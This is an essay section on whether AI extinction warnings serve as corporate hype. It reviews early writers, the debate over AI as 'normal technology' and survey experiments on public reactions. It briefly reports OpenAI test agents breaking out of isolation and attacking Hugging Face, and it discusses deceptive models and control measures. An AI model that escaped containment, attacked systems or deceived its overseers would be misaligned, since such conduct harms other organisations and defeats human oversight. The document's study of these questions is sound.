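Wiener also worried that people would give machines the wrong goals. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since real experience would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He wrote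 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his examples people discover the problem too late, but he did not argue that machines would try to stay switched on.

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, added the idea that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would design a better one still. He thought this could lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1966) later defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity, and called the runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was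 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

These texts refute the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. Companies may still use it that way, since a business can put an old and sincere idea to commercial use. The early writers also had some contact with the computer industry. Good gave his 1959 talk as a research lecture at IBM, which had also developed the draughts-playing machines that impressed Wiener.

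Good even combined danger with promise in the way that critics now regard as a sales pitch. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. As Gizmodo points out, people who quote the paper usually leave out both that sentence and the proviso about docility. Good had no such machine to sell. But a listener in 2026 could find the same combination attractive when it comes from a company, and the company would benefit however innocently the idea began.

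Writing before today's AI market existed did not make the early writers reliable forecasters either. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2023 the newest models still fell well short of superhuman intelligence.

### When a speaker's interest matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. Turing had nothing to sell when he gave his radio talk, and some of the people who repeat the four premises are billionaires, but neither fact makes the claims stronger or weaker.

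The hype argument does not have to commit this fallacy, because it is about the warnings' effects, and a true warning could still help to sell something. A critic commits it by arguing that because the warnings help the companies, there is no danger. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* came close. It said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation, and it dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. Price called this little short of reckless. He accepts that decision-makers often face noise, including attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, but thinks a good procedure tries to filter it out "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

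Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the seals in its booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was appalled by their advice, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and seven people died. The case shows how much harm can follow when people scorn those who warn them. But the hype argument is about speakers who might gain from making AI sound dangerous, and the engineers had nothing to gain from making the shuttle sound dangerous.

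Price's exception covers such speakers when listeners have to take their word for something. Anyone can examine the four premises without trusting the person who presents them. But outsiders cannot check a company's announcement that its unreleased model can break into banks, so it matters what the company gains from being believed. The same applies to people who offer reassurance. Brookings, whose commentary calls the danger remote, lists Meta as a donor, and Meta would prefer lawmakers to worry less. Brookings states that no donation influenced the piece. Meta's support is a reason to check the commentary's claims about AI progress against other sources, but it does not justify calling them false.

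An invented example shows how much a speaker's interest should count. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are dangerous and 70 are safe, so the probability that a given model is dangerous is 0.3 before anyone issues a warning. A company that likes attention warns about a dangerous model with probability 0.9 and about a safe one with probability 0.5. It will issue 27 justified warnings and 35 unjustified ones. After hearing a warning, a listener should put the probability of danger at 27 out of 62, or about 0.44.

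Suppose a neutral tester warns about 27 of the dangerous models and 7 of the safe ones. A warning from the tester then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.3 to 27 out of 34, or about 0.79. If a company warns about every model it makes, its warnings carry no information and the probability stays at 0.3. The table adds a company that rarely warns because warning harms it.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Probability of danger after a warning |
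|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from warnings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Neutral tester | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Company that always warns | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Company that loses from warnings | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The result depends on how much more likely the speaker is to warn about a dangerous model than about a safe one. If the speaker benefits from warning, that gap narrows and the result moves back towards 0.3. The result falls below 0.3 only if the speaker is more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones, as a company might be if it boasted about imaginary dangers and hid real ones. So a speaker's interest is usually a reason to give a warning less weight, but it doesn't refute the warning.

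### Whether companies lose by warning of extinction

Many defenders would put AI companies in the last row of the table. They argue that a business has no incentive to advertise a product by saying it may kill every customer. If the public believed this, governments would probably shut the industry down, and they would accept far greater sacrifices to prevent extinction than to prevent biased software or lost translation jobs. A company that only wanted to sound powerful could promise to cure cancer instead.

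Critics answer that warning of a distant danger does a company little harm today. A reputation for building powerful AI helps it raise money this year, while a ban, if there ever is one, would come in a later decade. Companies may also be able to rely on listeners who half believe them and are impressed enough to invest but not alarmed enough to prohibit anything. Many people find human extinction by software so outlandish that they hear the warning as a boast. They cannot imagine a government acting on it, so it doesn't occur to them that it could hurt the speaker.

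A company could also profit from warnings that leave its industry worse off. A ban would hit the whole industry, but the company that gives the most striking warning may get most of the attention.

The objection and the answer each depend on how much a warning raises the chance of a ruinous ban, as some invented figures show. If a company is worth a trillion dollars and its warning raises that chance by one percentage point, the warning costs it 10 billion dollars on average, and the company gains only if the warning brings in more than that. If the warning raises the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, the cost is 10 million dollars, which is cheap publicity for a company of that size.

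The critics' answer is therefore weaker now than it was in 2023, when most people placed the danger far in the future. Coxon's post put the deadline at the end of this decade, and Christiano spoke of six months. Neither spoke for a company, but a company whose own people say such things in public can no longer expect the danger to seem remote.

### Rejecting the premises without alleging marketing

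People can also reject the risk argument by rejecting one of its premises, whatever they think of the companies. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with people who fear extinction mostly about what that increase would lead to.

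Narayanan and Kapoor object that the first premise compares a machine with an unaided person, when people use tools and AI is one of them. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their technology lets them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI, and they consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. From this view they make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't count experiments in which a chatbot persuades someone to give a 20-pound bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

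The fourth premise matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor. They describe a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will acquire power, so they try to make sure those systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring dangerous power. Engineers can give each system access only to what it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit.

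They also expect businesses to be careful for selfish reasons. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its owner would shut it down. On this view, nobody would ever put Bostrom's paper-clip machine in charge of a factory, because it would have failed at smaller tasks first.

Defenders of the risk argument reply that a capable system might behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to detect deception. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they write that keeping AI under control without giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem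 particularly hard". That claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were in a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of an unproven system, but OpenAI contained them only after they had attacked another company.

Slow adoption protects people less than it may seem to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker who uses AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, and they consider the risks from hacking and biological weapons real. A system acting on its own would not have to wait either. They answer that the same defences would work in both cases, since a well-secured power grid is harder to attack whether the attacker is a person or a program. That is plausible if the program is about as capable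 as a skilled human criminal. It is less clear if the program is much better than any human at finding weaknesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan rule out such a program partly because they doubt the first premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Without an attempt to deflect it, the real chance was either zero or 100 percent, and further measurements settled which. Research might similarly show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is zero. For now, they argue, nobody can put a meaningful number on it, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They would presumably object to a starting probability of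 0.3 if the question were extinction rather than the danger of one model that people can test. Price holds that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of their theses, including that controlling AI is enough even if it lacks the right goals and that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority. The two sides disagree widely about how technology spreads and what machines could do, but neither has to show that the other is selling anything.

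Philosophers have concentrated on the third premise. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the risk argument needs a strong version of this premise, which neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems offered for it establish. The strength matters because a little money helps with almost any project, but few projects give anyone a reason to seize a country. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal but doubts that seeking power is one of them. It agrees that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general proof, or even a satisfactory formal statement, of the claim that power is such a goal. It also observes that Gallow's objections and Thorstad's earlier ones mainly find too little support for the premise, and do not claim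 to show that capable machines would not seek power.

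## Experiments on what warnings do to beliefs and to buying

Gallow and Thorstad ask whether a capable machine would seek power. Most people meet the risk argument in a headline and never reach that question. The effect claim, that hearing extinction warnings raises people's opinion of what AI can do, depends on what they take from the headline. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have come closest to testing the effect claim, although they were mainly interested in the distraction claim.

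### The Zurich headline experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting any answers.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its story, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about harms AI does now, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

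Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, or about 7 and 6 percent of the scale's four-point range. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 of every 100 readers moved up by one point and the rest did not move.

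Study 3 also used a scale from 1 to 10. The rise there was 0.31, only about 3 percent of the range, and it was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time, so three or four tests out of 69 would be expected to pass even if the headlines had no effect. The P-values in the table are adjusted for this, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

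| What respondents rated after existential headlines | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
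| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

So a few headlines slightly change what people believe AI could do to humanity. In Study 3, participants still thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than of causing present harms or benefits.

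### Harm is not the same as competence

This result only partly supports the effect claim, partly because of the question's wording. Hoes and Gilardi asked people "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but never will doesn't know which half of that question to answer. They noticed the problem after Study 1 and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. But they kept the capability question in Study 3, and the rises of 0.28 and 0.25 were both measured with it.

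The question is also about harm, and a flu virus can kill millions of people without being intelligent or able to do useful work. A reader who gives existential harm a higher rating may now think AI is more intelligent, or may just think its makers are careless.

One way around this is to look at outcomes the headlines did not mention. If extinction stories make AI seem more powerful in general, readers should also rate it as more capable of other things. There is a hint of this in Study 1, where existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In Study 3, with 1,800 more people, the rise was 0.12 and was not significant after correction. Even a solid result would be hard to interpret, because the immediate harms include biased decisions and misinformation as well as job losses. AI must be capable to take people's jobs, but a hiring program that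 makes biased decisions is doing its job badly.

A better test would be whether reading about extinction makes people think AI more capable of doing good. If it did, that would strongly support the hype argument. Hoes and Gilardi asked about benefits and plot each group's answers in Study 3, but the text of their article gives no estimate of how far the existential headlines moved those answers. Study 2 included a question that sounds even closer to the hype argument, on the "perceived power of AI", but the article itself gives no result for it. The article also gives no figures on whether doom or praise does more to raise people's opinion of the technology, which is the comparison a marketing department would find most useful. Hoes and Gilardi have put their data in a public archive, so anyone could run these comparisons.

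The control group read nothing, so part of the difference might also come from reading about AI at all, whatever the article said. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, avoids this problem. Its baseline group read a Wired article about AI that never mentions existential risk, while the others read warnings by Stuart Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. In the Zurich experiments, the groups that read about present harms or benefits could serve as the baseline.

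Finally, the participants read five warnings in a row and answered immediately. Someone who reads one such story in the news gets less exposure, and the effect may be gone by the time she chooses a chatbot for her firm. But she may also have read fifty such stories since 2023. We can't tell from answers given minutes after reading which of these differences matters more.

### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

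The same experiments are better evidence on the distraction claim, which Hoes and Gilardi designed them to test. If talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs, then people who have just read about extinction should worry less about those problems.

In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines thought that immediate harms would have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold and barely different from 0.049. But the same people also rated immediate harms as more likely, if anything, and the fall in impact did not replicate in Study 3. There, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, with an unadjusted P-value of 0.45. Those two numbers imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in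 Study 2.

The two studies differed in design as well as size. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, while in Study 3 each person rated all of them. People who rate a whole list may weigh the items against each other more carefully than people who see only one of each kind. This could explain some of the discrepancy, and if so, people reading the news may respond more like those in Study 2, since they don't rate lists of statements either. Still, the larger study found no effect, and present harms remained the main concern even among people who had just read that AI might end humanity.

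*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who takes the extinction risk seriously, argues that if Hoes was biased in reaching this conclusion, it was against the people who warn of extinction rather than for them. The post cites her announcement of the paper, which contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom".

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about. A person can worry about two things at once, but newspapers and foundations have to choose what to cover or fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes this distinction. It takes the Zurich result as evidence against the simple claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, but leaves open whether such talk shifts research money, expertise or regulators' attention. It also cites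 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes made a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### What frightened readers want done about AI

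Other experiments have measured what people want done about AI after reading something alarming. This matters for the claim that warnings benefit AI companies, because a warning that impresses readers is less useful as advertising if it also makes them want to restrain the companies.

One experiment on 1,200 Americans tested messages about AI catastrophe that appealed to fear, to hope or to both. The fearful message raised people's perception of the risk most. All the messages raised support for regulating AI, and the hopeful one raised it most because it also made people think that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. An AI company probably wouldn't want those results. But both fear and hope also made people more likely to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it, which might help a company's marketing, at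 least if the conversation turned to its product.

A larger experiment, in May 2024, used longer texts. About 3,000 Americans read either a cheerful mock news article about AI, a gloomy one of the same length on the same subjects, or only a short definition of AI. The gloomy article mostly covered problems such as job losses, errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots. Participants then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The gloomy article lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the cheerful one raised it by 0.40. After the gloomy article, support for further AI development fell by 0.67 points, about 11 percent of the scale's range, and support for federal regulation rose by 0.21.

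These effects may be somewhat overestimated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no such test for the control group, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. The direction of the effects still counts against the hype argument. On average, readers of the gloomy article expected less good from AI, though they could have concluded that a technology with such dangers must also be able to greatly improve medicine. The question was about good and bad effects, so it doesn't measure perceived capability, but it is close to what a buyer would want to know.

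Bingaman and colleagues tested a one-sentence extinction warning in 2021. They told some participants that, according to some people, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those participants, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who read no such message and 59 percent of people who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. A single sentence may be too weak a test, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything they would connect with the end of humanity.

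Choi (2023) found that when a text places AI's effects in the near future, people see more risk in AI but no more benefit. Warnings in 2026 give timelines of a few months or years, so experiments with vaguer texts may understate how much current warnings frighten people. But fear doesn't necessarily lead to action, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. If so, a company might benefit from the attention without facing restrictions.

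### A lecture at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 on the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both anonymous surveys.

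The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent, partly because the ranges were wide. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

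Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are far too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade with the argument.

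There was no control group, so it's hard to say what caused the change. A better design would send half of the audience to a lecture on something else and give both halves the same two surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher number after a talk arguing for that conclusion, though the anonymity should have helped. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with a provocative title, and half of them already put the probability at about 50% or higher. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise is too high. One of the two authors was also the speaker and had a book on sale.

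For comparison, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, gives an average rise of only 1.3 percent in people's estimates of the risk after they read arguments for it. When the researchers added counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which is a reason for caution about small changes in the stated probability of extinction, including those at Harvard.

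None of this establishes that the audience thought better of AI products, because Kestin and Soares did not ask what AI can do.

### Whether awe sells

Critics who use Campolo and Crawford's idea of enchanted determinism think mystery can make people want a product. There is good evidence that people who see AI as magical are keener to use it, but that evidence doesn't come from studies of warnings.

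Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in seven studies that people who know less about AI want to use it more. When they surveyed social media users, business students and online survey-takers, roughly two thirds to three quarters of each group expected the opposite. All 36 senior executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

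The first study compared 27 countries, using an index of AI skills and an Ipsos survey from late 2021. The public was less receptive to AI in countries with more AI expertise. A doubling of the expertise score went with a drop of about six percentage points in the share of people who welcomed AI products. Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, and adjusting for life expectancy, education and income together shrank the relationship by about two fifths.

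The other studies tested people's factual knowledge about AI with either 17 or 25 questions and measured how keen they were to use it.

| Study | Participants | Measure of keenness | Change for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Would use AI for four writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
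| 4 | 1,006 Americans, nationally representative | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Welcomes AI products in general (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 online participants | Preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| 7 | Same sample, other half of the design | Preference for AI on tasks that don't | +0.08 |

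These are modest differences. In Study 4, somebody with five more correct answers scored half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

To find out why, Tully and colleagues asked people in Study 4 whether AI seems magical, for example whether it "seems like wizardry" or has an air of mystique. People who knew less agreed more. Statistically, this sense of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10 points in the table, or perhaps a tenth to a third of the link between less knowledge and greater keenness.

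Study 5 is the most relevant to the hype argument because it also measured awe, fear and perceived capability. Tully and colleagues measured awe with statements such as "I feel that I am witness to something grand", and their fear questions included whether AI will turn against humans. For capability, people rated whether an algorithm could do seven things, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. People who got five fewer knowledge questions right scored about 0.7 points higher on awe, 0.65 higher on magic and 0.45 higher on fear, but 0.35 lower on capability, all on seven-point scales. So the people who were keener on AI products thought AI was less capable and feared it more.

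Tully and colleagues found that perceived capability did not explain why people who know less about AI are keener on it. They did not show that belief in AI's power never sells anything, so the finding does not refute the hype argument, which depends on perceived capability. When they held perceived capability and fear constant, the link between knowing less and being keener became stronger. This suggests that rating AI as capable makes people somewhat keener on it, that fear puts them off, or both. A critic could still argue that warnings sell AI by making it seem awe-inspiring, whatever people think it can do in detail. That differs from the usual argument, but it is plausible. The less knowledgeable people reported more awe and more fear, so the same person can feel both.

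The evidence for such an argument is incomplete because no one in these studies read an extinction warning. We can only guess whether a warning produces the kind of awe that goes with wanting to use AI, or only dread. Tully and colleagues also measured how much people knew about AI without changing it, so less knowledgeable people may have differed in other ways that nobody measured. In Study 7 they did randomly vary the kind of task, and the link between knowledge and wanting to use AI reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, as their theory predicted. They advise marketers to stress the apparent magic of AI products, which companies could do without frightening anyone, and caution that explaining how AI works may make it less appealing.

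### Whether fear sells

Three other lines of research suggest that fear of AI mostly puts consumers off. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises four experiments on adverts that present AI as superior to people. The start-up Artisan AI, for example, advertised an autonomous AI worker with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". In the experiments, such adverts made consumers see AI as a threat to humanity. They then thought less of the brand and were more inclined to boycott it.

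Claims about power made AI look frightening and drove customers away, which is the reverse of what the hype argument predicts. People who were already anxious about AI reacted most strongly, and those with little anxiety were neutral. The summary doesn't give effect sizes, so one can't tell how much business a company would lose. The researchers also tried adding that the AI is not conscious and is better than people only at particular tasks, and this reassured consumers. That message is close to the opposite of an AI executive's warning that a future system may escape human control.

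Even the word "AI" can deter buyers. Rogelberg (2024), in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, reports a study in which about 200 people considered products and services, such as televisions, vacuum cleaners and health services, described as either "AI-powered" or "high tech". According to Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, people were less willing to buy in every case when the description mentioned AI. They also had less emotional trust in the product, and their trust and willingness to buy were lower for riskier purchases such as cars. Gursoy puts some of this down to a fear that AI threatens human identity, because "nothing's supposed to be more intelligent than us". A simpler explanation for some of the products, suggested by Rogelberg's title, is that people may not see what the AI is for. That explanation doesn't apply to a chatbot, which people buy for its AI. People have also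 had two years since the study to get used to the label.

*How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* is the study that comes closest to showing consumers an extinction warning. It describes one survey and four experiments on how the idea that AI threatens human existence affects people's view of company messages about hotels and holidays, such as adverts for travel packages or a hotel's account of its good works. The threat made people more sceptical of the messages. The researchers attribute this to a zero-sum mindset, the belief that one side's gain must be another's loss. The effect appeared only in people who focus on possible gains, not in those who focus on avoiding losses.

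This is some evidence against the Straits Times column's idea that companies win trust by talking about danger, but it doesn't refute it. A hotel that advertises to people worried about AI isn't admitting that its own product is dangerous. An AI company that issues the warning itself may get credit for candour, but the experiments didn't test whether it does.

Kreps and colleagues found in 2023 that people use AI tools they don't trust, and that a major reason is that they expect later versions to be more trustworthy and to bring benefits that outweigh the risks. If this holds more widely, a brand's rating could fall without its sales falling. The finding also suggests how warnings could work as hype, because a warning about a very powerful future system could encourage the expectations that keep reluctant users from leaving.

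### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies exposes buyers or investors to an extinction warning and then measures their demand for AI products or shares, and no other published experiment appears to do so. Hoes and Gilardi used extinction warnings but did not measure demand, while Tully and colleagues measured demand without using warnings. The claim that extinction warnings sell AI therefore depends on combining results from different experiments, and those results don't fit together well. Warnings strengthen the belief that AI could do terrible harm, but the people who want to use AI more tend to be those who find it magical, and people who fear AI tend to like its sellers less.

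A proper test would not be difficult. Researchers could give one group a chief executive's warning that AI may cause extinction, a second group the same warning from a scientist with no stake in any company, a third an ordinary advert for the product, and a fourth an article about AI that mentions neither dangers nor impressive abilities. They could then ask everyone to rate present systems on a list of ordinary tasks like the one Tully and colleagues used. They could also offer everyone a choice between cash and a chatbot subscription, so that choosing the product means giving up money. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts. Comparing the first two groups would show whether it matters who gives the warning, which is a large part of what critics and defenders disagree about.

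The choice of participants matters at least as much. Most existing studies report averages over ordinary consumers, but AI companies also depend on a much smaller number of investors and corporate customers. Suppose a warning makes 300 people in 1,000 less willing to pay 20 dollars a month for a chatbot, though hardly any of them would have paid anyway, and persuades one fund manager to invest 50 million dollars. In an experiment on the 1,000, the warning would look like terrible marketing. Some critics think the real audience is investors, or managers afraid of being left behind. There is no experimental evidence for or against that version of the argument.

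## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Outside an experiment, a warning can change what people think of AI only if they notice it, and for a long time few seemed to. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low from August 2021 to September 2025. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. A smaller peak in August 2025 came with a far larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

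Searches are a rough measure of attention, because someone who hears about extinction on the news may not look it up. These figures also end a year before Coxon's post.

### A common worry that ranks low

Trippenbach and his co-author Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet about 60 percent said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that had held steady since a British government survey in 2023. Fifty-seven percent were concerned about jobs.

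These results are compatible because the questions are different. A person who is asked whether something worries her can say yes to that and to the next ten items, but when she ranks them she has to put some above others. If 60 people in 100 worry about runaway AI but each of them worries more about rent, war and a sick parent, a pollster will find that concern about AI is widespread but a low priority.

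Travis M.'s *Study Report*, for the website Clearer Thinking, found the same pattern among worries about AI itself. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, in that order. Handing over more and more control to AI came seventh. Superintelligence came 13th, just behind people secretly using AI for work such as school essays, though neighbouring items were too close to rank with confidence. Superintelligence still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other concern except the suffering of AI systems.

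About half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern. The others also read a longer description, which for superintelligence ended with the possible extinction of all life on earth. Average concern across the 16 items was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps participants had already made up their minds, since three quarters claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

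### Which messages make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

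Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

The test used only three messages per theme, a small sample in which one clumsy message can lower a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because they want public pressure for regulation and their paper recommends seeking it through concern about jobs and children. But they believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

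The result weakens the hype argument less than it seems to, because a message that impressed people without moving them to act would do badly in this test but could still be good advertising. The test therefore gives some support to critics who think companies can warn of extinction with little political harm to themselves, at least under 2025 conditions.

### Polls from the past year

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, and 63 percent said the same about AI escaping human control. "Somewhat likely" can cover almost any probability, so the 53 percent may include people who would put the chance at one in fifty if asked for a number.

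In October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation. AI seems to be a higher priority here than Seismic found in 2025, but the pollsters asked about each goal separately, so the answers can't show whether AI now ranks above war or the cost of living.

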